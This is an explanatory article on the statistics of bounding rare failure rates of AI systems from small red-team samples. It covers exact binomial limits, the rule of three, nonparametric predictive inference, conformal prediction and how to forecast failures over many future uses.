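# Bounding rare failure rates of AI systems from small red-team samples without a distributional model

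## What can a few hundred red-team attempts say about a rare failure?

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. For a language model, the attack is usually a prompt meant to get an answer the model should refuse to give, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. A human or automated grader then decides whether the answer was harmful. AI developers run these tests before releasing a model and publish the results as part of the case that it is safe enough to use.

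The tests are small. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight widely used test suites and found between 250 and 2,100 items in each. Deployment is on another scale: Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day. A behaviour that turns up once in 100,000 queries will probably never appear in a test of that size, and will appear about 10,000 times in every billion uses. (Even that supposes that test prompts resemble real ones, which is often doubtful.)

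### Trials and failure rates

A trial is one test attempt, which the grader scores as pass or fail or, in some tests, by severity. The failure rate, p, is the long-run proportion of trials of a given kind that end in failure. A test can contain several kinds of trial, each with its own failure rate.

Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a 2023 model, which reported harmful results on four of 328 held-out prompts. The testers sampled five answers to every prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card reports only the number of prompts that produced harmful results. That number is a sound basis for estimating how many such prompts can produce a harmful answer. It can't be used to work out how often a user would receive one, because the card omits the number of harmful answers. Adaptive attacks make the same problem worse. By Kaur's accounting, an expert who sends a hundred probes, shaping each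 one by the reply to the last, has run only one trial.

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts on a model and sees no failures. In each attempt, or trial, the team draws a prompt using the same fixed procedure, sends it once in a fresh conversation, and marks the single answer pass or fail. The example is invented, but its size is ordinary. StrongREJECT, one of the eight suites, has 313 prompts.

### The error bar that vanishes

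An observed failure rate of 0 out of 300 does not mean that the true rate is zero. The usual way to express this uncertainty is an error bar. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) urged developers to report one with every score, at a time when most published scores had none. Miller treats the test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions and relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent draws has a roughly normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If p̂ is the observed proportion of failures in n trials, the standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), and the 95% interval is p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

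When p̂ = 0, the standard error is also 0, so the interval runs from 0 to 0 whether there were three trials or three million. The formula also gives an impossible result for one failure in 300 trials, where the interval runs from −0.32% to 0.99% even though a failure rate can't be negative.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a position paper about this kind of breakdown, reports zero-width error bars on real results from a 20-question tool-use test and a 15-question mathematics contest. It also describes simulations that drew true success rates at random and generated small data sets from each. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% CLT interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data to imitate fresh samples, also did badly. If all 300 attempts in a sample pass, it gives a zero-width interval, because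 every resample also contains only passes.

For rare failures, the interval contains the true rate much less often than 92.5% of the time. The simulation behind that figure spread the true rate evenly between 0 and 1, so only about one draw in a hundred had a failure rate below 1%, the range that matters most to a red team that has found no failures. Suppose the true rate is one in 1,000. The chance that 300 attempts produce no failures is 0.999^300, about 74%, in which case the interval is the single point zero and misses the true rate. The "95%" interval therefore contains the true rate at most 26% of the time.

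Miller recommended the formula for evaluations with a large number of questions, but Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a sample size that counts as large enough. For rare failures, whether a sample is large enough depends on the expected number of failures, n × p, which can stay below one for thousands of trials.

### The exact limit and the rule of three

A better answer takes two lines of algebra. If the trials are independent and each fails with probability p, the probability that all n pass is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p grows. Set it equal to 5% and solve for p:

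(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 300 attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 0.99%. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 attempts would be less than one in twenty, so the analyst rejects those rates.

This is the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, the exact confidence interval for a failure rate p. It comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of failures in n independent trials with the same p. When there are k failures, the upper limit is the p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 5%. One failure in 300 raises the limit to 1.57%. The two-sided version allows at most a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which gives an upper limit of 1.22% for zero failures in 300. Both versions are called "95%", so a report should state which one it uses.

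The rule of three is an easily remembered approximation of the same limit. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, or 1% for 300 trials. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended that surgeons remember the rule, for samples above 30, whenever they read of a complication rate of zero. Kaur applies the exact formula to AI tests, where no failures in 520 prompts gives a limit of 0.57% and none in 2,100 gives 0.14%. The limit is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so lowering it to one in 100,000 takes nearly 300,000 trials without a failure.

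Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson score interval (a corrected normal approximation) or a Bayesian interval to Clopper–Pearson, which has at least 95% coverage whatever the true p but which they consider too wide in practice. This objection has little force when 300 attempts produce no failures, because the two-sided Wilson interval then ends at 1.26%, which is slightly wider than Clopper–Pearson's. For a safety claim, a guarantee that holds at every p also seems worth accepting a somewhat wider interval.

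A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the true rate in at least 95% of repetitions of the whole test. It does not mean that this particular rate has a 95% probability of lying below 0.99%. That claim requires a credible interval, which depends on a prior, a distribution for p that the analyst chooses before seeing the data. If the prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 300 passes give a 95% credible upper limit of 0.99%, which matches the confidence limit to two decimal places. The two limits would differ under another prior.

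### What the trials must have in common

The derivation above requires independent trials, meaning that the result of one does not change the probability of failure in another. Exchangeability is a weaker condition, which requires only that every ordering of the same results be equally probable. If a team draws prompts without replacement from a finite pool, its trials are exchangeable but not independent, since each failing prompt drawn leaves fewer in the pool. A red-teamer who improves with practice breaks exchangeability, because failures will tend to come late.

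Exchangeability alone can support firm conclusions. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) compares a new document's score with the scores of m human-written documents. It proves that if all m + 1 documents' scores are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, the new document's rank is equally likely to be any number from 1 to m + 1, whatever the distribution of scores.

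Methods with that property are distribution-free, or nonparametric. A parametric model is a family of distributions in which a few numbers specify each distribution. Jones and colleagues use one as a baseline when they study elicitation probabilities, which are the chances that a sampled answer to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. They fit a normal curve, specified by its mean and standard deviation, to transformed elicitation probabilities and use it to predict values more extreme than any in the sample. These predictions depend on the curve having the right shape where there are no data. The choice of family is a real assumption for severity scores and elicitation probabilities, but it matters little for pass/fail scores because p alone determines a distribution over two outcomes.

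### Three questions that people confuse

After a system passes 300 trials, "How safe is it?" can mean at least three things: what its failure rate is, whether it will fail the next trial, or whether it will fail any of the next m trials.

The Clopper–Pearson limit is a confidence limit on the failure rate, p. If p were known, the next trial would fail with probability p, and m independent trials would include at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. The table gives these probabilities for five possible true rates.

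| True failure rate p (also the chance that the next trial fails) | Chance of 300 passes in 300 trials | Chance of at least one failure in 10,000 further trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | practically 100% |
| 0.1% | 74.1% | 99.995% |
| 0.01% | 97.0% | 63.2% |
| 0.001% | 99.7% | 9.5% |
| 0.0001% | 99.97% | 1.0% |

At every rate except 1%, the red team will probably see no failures, so that result does little to distinguish the other four rates. Yet across those four, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 uses ranges from 1% to near certainty. A red team can therefore be right that the next attempt will almost surely pass and still know very little about whether the next 10,000 will include a failure.

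Jones and colleagues ask whether, after 100 jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) have not worked, any of 10,000 more from the same source will. They give each query its own probability pᵢ of eliciting a failure, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 minus the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). Developers need this number for harms where a single failure could be catastrophic.

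Treating the upper limit of 0.99% as the failure rate, for safety's sake, gives a 99.995% chance of a failure within 1,000 uses, but 300 passes are no evidence that a failure is so likely. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95% bounds may backfire in this way when analysts reuse them in predictions or decisions. Drug regulators require the rule of three for side effects that no trial participant had, and according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* this can similarly make an unseen side effect look more frequent than it is.

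### When the evidence does not fix a probability

The paper on zero numerators proposes putting all the available information into a prior and carrying the full distribution forward. But sometimes the information does not single out one distribution. Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, describes a bag of 100 marbles, with 30 red and the rest an unknown mix of blue and yellow. The probability of drawing red is 0.3, but the probability of drawing blue could be anything from 0 to 0.7. Choosing 0.35 by symmetry would add an unchecked assumption about the mix.

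Halpern keeps every distribution that fits. The lower probability of an event is the smallest value that any of these distributions gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Blue therefore has a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 0.7. The difference between the two is the imprecision, which is 0.7 for blue and 0 for red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each hold one exact opinion. The bounds cover everything compatible with the data and the stated assumptions, and unlike a confidence interval, they have no confidence level such as 95%.

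In a second example from Halpern, due to the philosopher Henry Kyburg, someone who knows nothing about a coin's bias assigns heads a probability of 1/2 and treats the tosses as independent. That person must then be more than 99.9% sure of getting between 498,000 and 502,000 heads in a million tosses, which is absurd when the bias is unknown. An analyst who picks a single failure rate after 300 passes and projects it over a million uses makes the same mistake. Nonparametric predictive inference (NPI) instead derives a lower and an upper probability for the next trial from Hill's assumption, a condition on where a new observation falls among the old ones.

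## How does nonparametric predictive inference turn past observations into bounds on the next one?

Suppose a red team collects n answers and a grader rates each from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst harm on the scale). The ratings divide the scale into n + 1 gaps: one below the lowest, one above the highest and the rest between neighbouring ratings. NPI is based on a 1968 proposal by the statistician Bruce Hill, which treats the next observation as equally likely to fall in each gap.

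### Hill's assumption

Frank Coolen of Durham University has done most to develop NPI. Coolen (2005), in *On Nonparametric Predictive Inference and Objective Bayesianism*, states Hill's assumption, written A(n), in three parts. The observations X₁, …, Xₙ are exchangeable. Ties have probability zero. Finally, given the observed values in ascending order, x(1) < x(2) < … < x(n),

P(x(j−1) < Xₙ₊₁ < x(j)) = 1/(n + 1), for j = 1, …, n + 1.

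In general, x(0) is minus infinity and x(n+1) is plus infinity. If every score must lie in a known range, called the bounding interval, the ends of that range replace them, so here x(0) = 0 and x(n+1) = 1. A(n) fixes how much probability each gap receives, regardless of the gap's width, but does not specify how that probability is spread within the gap.

Graders often score in steps of 0.1, so ties are common. Hill's version for tied data uses closed gaps, which include their end points. If five scores all equal 0.1, four of the gaps shrink to that single point, which gives it a probability of 4/(n + 1).

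### From ranks to predictions

If n + 1 scores are exchangeable and have no ties, the last one is equally likely to take any rank. Mandap and colleagues used this fact to screen documents. The other n scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps, including the open-ended ones below the lowest score and above the highest. The last score's rank determines which gap it falls in, so if it is third lowest, it falls in the third gap. It therefore has probability 1/(n + 1) of falling in any given gap.

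That argument holds before anyone has seen the scores. Hill's assumption keeps the probability at 1/(n + 1) afterwards, which exchangeability alone does not justify. Suppose an analyst knows that scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the first score is 0.02. The second score then has a 2% chance of being lower, but under A(1) the chance is 50%. Exchangeability guarantees only that the chance averages 50% over all possible first scores.

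A(n) is therefore a judgement that the values of past scores carry no information about where the next one will rank. By contrast, according to Coolen's *Imprecise predictive inference based on low stochastic structure assumptions*, a parametric model links the ranks of future observations to the values already seen, so predictions based purely on exchangeability no longer hold after the data are observed.

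*Bayesian Nonparametric Prediction and Statistical Inference* (Hill, 1989) gives an example where the judgement is exactly right. Geologists rank rocks by hardness by testing which rock scratches which. Any numbers attached to the ranking are arbitrary, so they can't be used to predict where the next rock will rank.

In Hill's harder example, you know the weights of all but one of 100,000 emperor penguins, no two of which weigh the same. The heaviest known penguin weighs 1,000 pounds, and the other known weights are all below 100. The question is whether the missing penguin is as likely to be the heaviest as to hold any other rank. Hill argued that anyone who has seen one 1,000-pound penguin no longer has grounds for ruling out a heavier one, although the natural reaction is to rule it out. The same reasoning applies to a red team that has just seen a far worse answer than it thought possible.

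Hill also acknowledged limits to the rule. Someone who knew the population's average weight could work out the missing weight. And A(n) implies A(j) for every smaller j, so accepting the rule for 99,999 penguins commits you to accepting it for one penguin, where it is much less convincing. Hill explained that A(n) is at best an approximation, and that small departures from it can build up when reasoning from large samples down to small ones. That description also seems fair for a red team that knows little about how severity scores are distributed.

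### Counting the gaps

Let B be any set of possible scores, such as all those above 0.4. The lower and upper probabilities that the next score falls in B are

lower = (number of gaps wholly inside B)/(n + 1),
upper = (number of gaps that touch B)/(n + 1).

The n past observations divide the line into n + 1 gaps, and the next observation has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of falling in each gap, with no assumption about where within the gap it falls. The lower probability that it falls in a set B is the total for the gaps that lie entirely inside B, and the upper probability is the total for all gaps that overlap B.

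Suppose a red team has 19 severity scores, running from 0.01 to 0.18 in steps of 0.01, plus one of 0.29. They sum to 2.0 and all lie below 0.4. The scores divide the range of possible values into 20 gaps, and the next score has a 5% probability of falling in each.

| Next score exceeds | Gaps inside | Gaps touched | Lower probability | Upper probability | Share of the 19 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
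| 0.105 | 9 | 10 | 45% | 50% | 47.4% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 5% | 10% | 5.3% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5% | 0 |

In every row, the bounds contain the share actually observed. The imprecision is always 5 percentage points because each threshold falls inside one gap.

The last two rows matter most for safety. The chance that the next score exceeds 0.4 lies between 0 and 1/20, and so does the chance that it exceeds 0.9. A threshold of 0.999 would give the same bounds. A developer therefore cannot use NPI to distinguish the risk of an answer slightly worse than any seen so far from the risk of a catastrophic one. More testing lowers both upper probabilities equally. After 299 scores, all below 0.4, each would be 1/300.

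Distinguishing the chance of exceeding 0.4 from the chance of exceeding 0.9 requires an assumption about how probability is distributed within the top gap. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Posterior Inference via Hill's Prediction Model*, spread the probability evenly within each gap, which would give chances of 4.2% and 0.7%. A normal curve with the mean and standard deviation of the 19 scores gives about one in 120,000 and less than one in 10³⁰. No score is near 0.9, so the data can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

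It would be easy to misread the 5% as a ceiling on the system's failure rate. Suppose the system really does exceed 0.4 in 10% of trials. It still has a 13.5% chance of producing 19 scores below 0.4, and its next trial then exceeds 0.4 with probability 10%, twice the upper probability. The 95% Clopper–Pearson limit for no failures in 19 trials is 14.6%, which does allow for such a system. NPI's figure is lower because it answers a different question, about the next trial, and because it rests on Hill's judgement about ranks. (With pass/fail data, s failures in n trials give bounds of s/(n + 1) and (s + 1)/(n + 1) for a failure on the next trial.)

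### From Hill to Augustin and Coolen

The idea of using the gaps predates Hill. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested it in 1939 and credited it to "Student", the pen name of William Gosset. Harold Jeffreys used the case n = 2 for normal measurements with unknown mean and variance. According to Hill, Arthur Dempster gave the first clear formal statement in 1963 and thought the rule had no Bayesian interpretation. Hill's 1968 paper supplied one, using a deliberately vague prior on the make-up of a finite population.

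Hill once suggested that A(n) "constitutes the fundamental solution to the problem of induction", but few statisticians adopted it. *Nonparametric Predictive Inference*, an introductory web page from Durham University, plausibly attributes this to A(n) giving a single probability to very few events, which makes it of little use to anyone who insists on single probabilities. From the mid-1990s, Coolen and colleagues accepted bounds on probabilities instead, and used them to develop methods for comparing groups, predicting lifetimes and scheduling the replacement of machine parts.

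Augustin and Coolen (2004) proved in *Nonparametric predictive inference and interval probability* that these bounds are coherent. In the betting interpretation of the philosopher and statistician Peter Walley, your lower probability for an event is the most you would pay for a ticket worth £1 if it happens, and your upper probability is the least you would accept for selling one. With the 19 scores, you would pay nothing for a ticket on the next score exceeding 0.4, and would sell one for 5p or more. Coherence means that nobody can combine bets at those prices, all placed at one moment, to guarantee you a loss.

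A finite set of bets can't lose in every outcome if each ticket is bought at or below the lower probability or sold at or above the upper probability. Many ordinary probability distributions put 5% in each gap, and under any one of them, each of these bets has an expected gain of at least zero. The total expected gain is then also at least zero, which would be impossible if the bets lost money in every outcome.

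Augustin and Coolen also proved that the method stays consistent when new data arrive. Coolen illustrates this with one observation, x₁. The chance that X₃ falls below x₁ is 1/2. It rises to 2/3 if X₂ is below x₁ and falls to 1/3 if X₂ is above. The two cases are equally likely, so the chances average to the original 1/2. In the red team's case, a twentieth score of 0.5 would change the bounds for exceeding 0.4 from 0 and 1/20 to 1/21 and 2/21. The bounds for exceeding 0.9 would become 0 and 1/21.

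Coherence is a fairly weak requirement, since it concerns consistency and not accuracy. Someone who gave every uncertain event a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1 would also avoid a sure loss.

### Scores known only within a range

Graders don't always produce an exact number. Suppose two of them disagree about the answer that scored 0.29 and agree only that it deserves no more than 0.6, while the other 18 scores stay the same. Statisticians call a score interval-censored when it is known only to lie within a range, and *Nonparametric predictive inference for interval-censored data* (Loots and Coolen, 2026) extends NPI to such scores.

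The most cautious treatment is to try every value the disputed score could have, then keep the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. If the disputed score is 0.29, the chance that the next score exceeds 0.4 is between 0 and 5%. If it is 0.5, the chance is between 5% and 10%, so the combined bounds are 0 and 10%. The upper bound on the chance of exceeding 0.9 stays at 5%, because the disputed score can't be that high. Loots and Coolen call these the completion bounds and describe them as the widest statement that exchangeability alone supports.

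Loots and Coolen propose narrower bounds that combine two calculations. The first divides a censored score's probability equally among all the scores whose ranges lie inside its own, including itself. The disputed score's 1/20 is split between itself and the 18 exact scores, which leaves it with 1/380, so the upper probability of exceeding 0.4 is 1/20 + 1/380, or 5.3%. The second gives the Turnbull estimator, a standard estimate of a distribution from censored data, a weight of n/(n + 1) and lets the remaining 1/(n + 1) lie anywhere. The estimator puts no probability above 0.4 here, so the upper probability is 5%. Loots and Coolen then take the smaller lower bound and the larger upper bound, which gives 0 to 5.3%.

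The sharing rule follows from treating all possible orderings as equally likely, provided that any two ranges are either nested or disjoint. For ranges that partly overlap, the rule is a proposal without that justification. In simulations of inspection schemes, the combined bounds were calibrated both for events fixed in advance and for the rank of a further observation, but the bounds from the Turnbull estimator alone were not.

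Going from 10% down to 5.3% looks risky for red-teaming because it relies on Loots and Coolen's assumption that the process that blurs an observation is independent of its true value. Graders may well disagree most about the strangest answers, which could also be the most harmful. Loots and Coolen prove that the completion bounds are calibrated however the observations are blurred, so a safety case should probably use those bounds and accept the 10%.

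### The same partition in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a popular way to put error bars on machine-learning predictions. It produces a set of values that contains the next observation with at least a chosen probability, 1 − α, assuming only exchangeability. In machine learning, the set usually depends on covariates, which are known features of the new case. Without covariates, and with the observations themselves as the ranking score, the set contains every value y for which p(y) is greater than α, where p(y) is the fraction of the n + 1 values (the n past observations plus y itself) that are at least as large as y.

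Datta, Polson and colleagues (2025) prove in *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* that this recipe divides the line into exactly the gaps of Hill's assumption. If y lies between the kth and the (k+1)th ordered scores, then p(y) = (n − k + 1)/(n + 1), so p(y) changes only when y crosses a past score. For the 19 scores and α = 5%, any y above 0.29 has p(y) = 1/20, so the recipe drops it and the 95% prediction set runs from 0 to 0.29. At 99%, the recipe drops nothing and the set is the whole scale. Ruling out the top gap at that level takes at least 99 scores.

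Conformal prediction uses the gaps to build a set, with a guarantee about how often such sets contain the next observation over repeated samples. Nonparametric predictive inference gives each gap a probability of 1/(n + 1) for the data in hand, which requires an extra step that Datta and colleagues call a bridge.

Part of NPI's output remains valid without the bridge. Suppose the red team fixes the threshold of 0.4 before testing. NPI gives an upper probability of 5% for exceeding 0.4 only if all 19 scores are below 0.4. If the next score then exceeds 0.4, it must be the highest of the 20, which has a probability of 1/20 under exchangeability. So the probability that a team reports 5% and the next score then exceeds 0.4 is at most 5%, whatever the distribution of scores. For the system that exceeds 0.4 in 10% of trials, this probability is only 1.35%, because the team rarely reports 5%.

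Cella and Martin (2020), in *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction*, turn this property into a general requirement. For every event and every α, the chance that the event happens and its upper probability is at most α must be no more than α. They show that conformal prediction meets this requirement if an event's upper probability is the largest p(y) among the values in the event. With the recipe above, this method agrees with NPI for any event of the form "the next score exceeds t". For other events, its bounds can be far wider. For example, it gives an upper probability of 100% that the next score is below 0.105, while NPI gives 55%.

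Cella and Martin also argue that no single probability distribution can meet their requirement unless the person choosing it already knows the true one. In a related simulation, they tested a flexible Bayesian model, the Dirichlet process, on samples of 20. Its 90% prediction intervals contained the next observation 88.3% of the time for normal data but only 73.1% for Cauchy data, which include many extreme values. The model's prior was centred on a normal curve, so a different prior might have done better, but a red team worried about rare disasters has little basis for choosing that prior well.

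### The sure-loss objection

A Bayesian normally starts with a joint distribution for all the observations, past and future, and derives predictions by conditioning on the data. Hill proved that no countably additive joint distribution yields his 1/(n + 1) for every possible data set. Writers often credit this result to David Lane and William Sudderth, but Lane and Sudderth (1978) credit Hill in *Diffuse Models for Sampling and Predictive Inference*.

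Countable additivity is the standard rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Finite additivity requires this only for finite lists. Lane and Sudderth showed that finitely additive distributions with Hill's property exist for every n.

Two scores are enough to show where countable additivity fails. Let X₁ and X₂ be exchangeable and never equal, and suppose that X₂ falls below X₁ with probability 1/2 whatever the value of X₁. Let t be any threshold.

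1. Averaging over values of X₁ up to t, the chance that X₁ ≤ t and X₂ is lower still is half the chance that X₁ ≤ t.
2. In that event, both scores are at most t. When both are at most t, each is equally likely to be the lower, so the same chance is also half the chance that both are at most t.
3. The chance that X₁ ≤ t therefore equals the chance that both are at most t, which leaves a probability of zero for X₁ ≤ t < X₂.

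Whenever X₁ is less than X₂, some fraction lies between them, and all the fractions can be arranged in one infinite list. Under countable additivity, if every event in an infinite list has probability zero, the probability that at least one of them occurs is also zero. So X₁ < X₂ would have probability zero, but exchangeability makes it 1/2.

Step 3 is odd even without the contradiction. Anyone who adopted Hill's rule as a model before testing would have to give zero probability to the first score being below 0.4 and the second above it, which hardly any red team would believe.

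A finitely additive model avoids the contradiction by allowing infinitely many events of probability zero to have a combined probability of one half, but anyone who bets according to it can be led into a sure loss. Suppose the bettor pays 50p for a ticket worth £1 if the second score is higher than the first. An opponent then asks for infinitely many free tickets, one for each fraction in the list. Each pays £1 if its fraction is the first in the list to lie between a lower first score and a higher second one. The bettor gives each of these events probability zero, so is willing to give the tickets away. If the second score is lower, the bettor loses the 50p. If it is higher, the bettor collects £1 but pays out £1 on exactly one of the free tickets, and so still loses 50p.

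Datta and colleagues, writing in December 2025, state the general result and apply it to conformal prediction. They find that in any finitely additive exchangeable model that follows Hill's rule at every sample size, an event can have a lower overall probability than it has in each of the separate cases that together cover every possibility. This failure, called non-conglomerability, lets an opponent build a sure loss from an infinite list of bets. Hill reports that Lane and Sudderth proved the rule coherent, which is consistent with this result because their kind of coherence concerns only finitely many bets.

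The rule cannot hold for all possible data sets, even at n = 1, as the argument with two scores shows. Larger samples don't help, because A(n) implies A(1). Datta and colleagues call the problem sequential because they consider the rule legitimate at each fixed n, which is right for a single data set already in hand.

Nobody will offer a red team infinitely many bets, but NPI has a related weakness that needs only one bet at a time. After one score, NPI charges exactly 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if the next score is higher. An opponent could bet on "higher" whenever the first score is below 0.1 and on "lower" otherwise. If scores are independent and a proportion q of them fall below 0.1, the opponent wins with probability 1/2 + q(1 − q), which can be as high as 75%. The advantage shrinks as data accumulate. With 19 scores, the same strategy applied to whether the next score will exceed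 them all earns at most about 3.6p per £1 ticket, which is still large compared with the ticket's 5p price. The opponent can profit because NPI ignores the information a score's size gives about its rank.

Coolen replies by claiming less for the bounds, recommending NPI as "objective input in subjective decision processes". The lower and upper probabilities are only what follows from a particular way of representing the data and a judgement of exchangeability, and nobody has to bet on them. They also depend on a judgement made after seeing the data, so they need no earlier joint model. Coolen defines no bounds for n = 0 and says that only 0 and 1 would be consistent with NPI at that point. Someone who followed this advice would refuse to give away the free tickets in the example above, because the opponent asks for them before the first score arrives.

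Bissiri and colleagues also do without the joint model. Their predictions depend on the observed data but are not conditional probabilities derived from a distribution for those data. They prove that the simulated future observations become exchangeable only in the limit. Datta and colleagues allow for such positions. Their theorems don't affect the coverage guarantee of conformal prediction, and they accept that sets or bounds can replace a single distribution as the basic object. They advise using calibrated methods as a final check and not carrying the results forward as beliefs to be updated and combined.

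Coolen's position works well for a red team with one set of scores and a question about the next trial. It is harder to defend if the team uses the bounds in a longer chain of calculations, which Datta and colleagues warn against.

Observed data can show that exchangeability is a poor assumption. Coolen imagines 1,000 spins of a coin in which the first 416 come up heads and the remaining 584 tails. An analyst who saw that sequence would be foolish to treat spin 1,001 as exchangeable with the rest. Similarly, if a red team's high scores all come in the last week of testing, its testers have probably learned something, and the gaps between scores should no longer be given equal probabilities. But a developer allowed to decide which trials count as exchangeable after seeing the scores can also discard the inconvenient ones. The one-in-twenty guarantee for a threshold fixed in advance does not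 hold under that kind of selection, so the team needs to write down its rules for excluding trials before testing starts.

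## What do the bounds imply for thousands or millions of future uses?

Under NPI, after 300 trials without a failure, the chance that the next use fails is at most 1 in 301. But a developer deciding whether to release a system needs a forecast for all the uses that will follow. *Low structure imprecise predictive inference for Bayes' problem* (Coolen, 1998) extended the method to pass/fail trials and to any number of future trials.

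### A hidden value behind each trial

Hill's assumption concerns values that can be ordered, and a list of passes and fails has no useful order. Coolen dealt with this by adapting a thought experiment that Thomas Bayes used in 1763. Bayes imagined a ball landing on a table and fixing a line, then more balls landing on either side of it. In Coolen's version, every trial has a hidden value on a line, and trials with values above a cut-off fail while the rest pass. Nobody observes the values or the cut-off. For a red team, the hidden value might be how strongly a prompt pushes the model towards a harmful answer, but the calculation doesn't depend on what it is.

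Bayes gave the position of the first ball a prior distribution. Coolen leaves the cut-off completely unknown and applies A(n) to the hidden values.

Suppose s of n trials failed. The cut-off must lie between the s-th and the (s + 1)-th highest hidden values. The next trial's value has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of falling in each gap. There are s gaps above the s-th highest value, and a trial that lands in any of them must fail, so the lower probability of failure is s/(n + 1). A trial that lands in the same gap as the cut-off may or may not fail, so including that gap gives an upper probability of (s + 1)/(n + 1).

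### No failures so far

With m future uses there are n + m hidden values, and the worst is equally likely to belong to any trial or use, so it belongs to one of the n trials with probability n/(n + m). If it does, and all the trials passed, then the worst value is below the cut-off and every future use passes too. The lower probability of no failure in the m future uses is therefore n/(n + m).

If the worst value belongs to a future use, that use may fail or pass, depending on the cut-off. So the upper probability of at least one failure is m/(n + m), and the lower probability is 0.

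Coolen and Coolen-Schrijner, in *Nonparametric predictive inference for voting systems*, explain such results one step at a time. After 300 clean trials, the lower probability that the next use passes is 300/301. If it passes, there are 301 clean results, and the lower probability for the following use is 301/302. The lower probability that all of the next m uses pass is the product of m such fractions, which simplifies to 300/(300 + m).

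Multiplying 300/301 by itself m times overstates the chance of a failure in m future uses, because it ignores that each pass is further evidence that the system is reliable. For 1,000 uses, it gives a 96.4% chance of a failure, while the correct upper probability is 76.9%.

| Future uses (m) | Upper probability of at least one failure after 300 clean trials | Clean trials needed to bring it down to 5% |
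|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 19 |
| 15 | 4.8% | 285 |
| 100 | 25% | 1,900 |
| 300 | 50% | 5,700 |
| 10,000 | 97.1% | 190,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.97% | 19,000,000 |

The last column follows from setting m/(n + m) equal to 0.05, which gives n = 19m. A team needs 19 clean trials for every future use it wants to cover, or 99 for an upper probability of 1%. Aboalkhair (2012), in *Nonparametric Predictive Inference for System Reliability*, tabulates the same requirement for machines with ten essential parts, which need 190 clean tests at the 5% level and 990 at the 1% level. The largest AI test suite Kaur examined has 2,100 items, so a perfect score on it would cover 110 uses at the 5% level.

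### Where the 25% comes from

Part of this result can be derived without hidden values. Suppose that exactly one of 400 exchangeable attempts will fail, and that the red team makes the first 300. The chance that the failure is among the other 100 is 25%. If two or more attempts will fail, the test is less likely to miss all of them. So for any system, the chance that 300 trials produce no failures and a failure then occurs within the next 100 uses is at most 25%.

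A team that already has its clean result can apply the 25% only if it also accepts Hill's judgement. For m uses, it has to accept Hill's A(n) at every sample size from n to n + m − 1, which is a much stronger assumption for a million uses than for one.

Some systems can exceed the 25% bound, just as they can exceed the bound for a single use. For example, a system that fails 1% of the time can pass 300 trials and still have a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next 100 uses.

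### How many failures to expect

For a million uses, the upper probability of at least one failure is 99.97% and the lower probability is 0, so we learn almost nothing from the bounds about whether a failure will occur. The same 300 trials are more informative about the number of failures.

After 300 trials without a failure, at least 10,000 of a million future uses can fail only if the 10,000 worst hidden values all belong to future uses. The probability that none of the 300 trials drew a value from the worst 1% is about 0.99^300, so the upper probability of at least 10,000 failures is about 4.9%. (The same calculation gives the Clopper–Pearson limit of 0.99%.) The upper probability is 74% for at least 1,000 failures and 97% for at least 100. The 300 trials are therefore fairly good evidence against 10,000 failures in a million uses, but almost no evidence against 100.

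Tolerating even one failure sharply reduces the testing required. By the 19-to-1 rule, requiring no failures in 11 uses takes 209 clean trials at the 5% level. If one failure is acceptable, 37 clean trials are enough, according to Aboalkhair's figures for a machine that needs ten of its 11 parts. For many uses, allowing one failure lowers the requirement from 19 clean trials per use to about 3.5. This doesn't help when a single failure would be catastrophic.

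### When some trials have failed

The general method counts orderings. With two trials (T) and two future uses (U), listed from the worst hidden value to the mildest, the six orderings TTUU, TUTU, TUUT, UTTU, UTUT and UUTT are equally likely. If one trial failed and the other passed, the cut-off for failure lies between the two Ts. In the three orderings that start with U, at least one use must fail. In TUTU and TUUT, a use might fail. The probability that at least one use fails is therefore between 3/6 and 5/6.

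For larger numbers, Coolen's formula does the counting. Let R be any set of possible numbers of future failures, r(1) < r(2) < … < r(t), and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things from a. After s failures in n trials, the upper probability that the number of failures in m uses belongs to R is

[1/C(n + m, n)] × Σ [C(s + r(j), s) − C(s + r(j−1), s)] × C(n − s + m − r(j), n − s),

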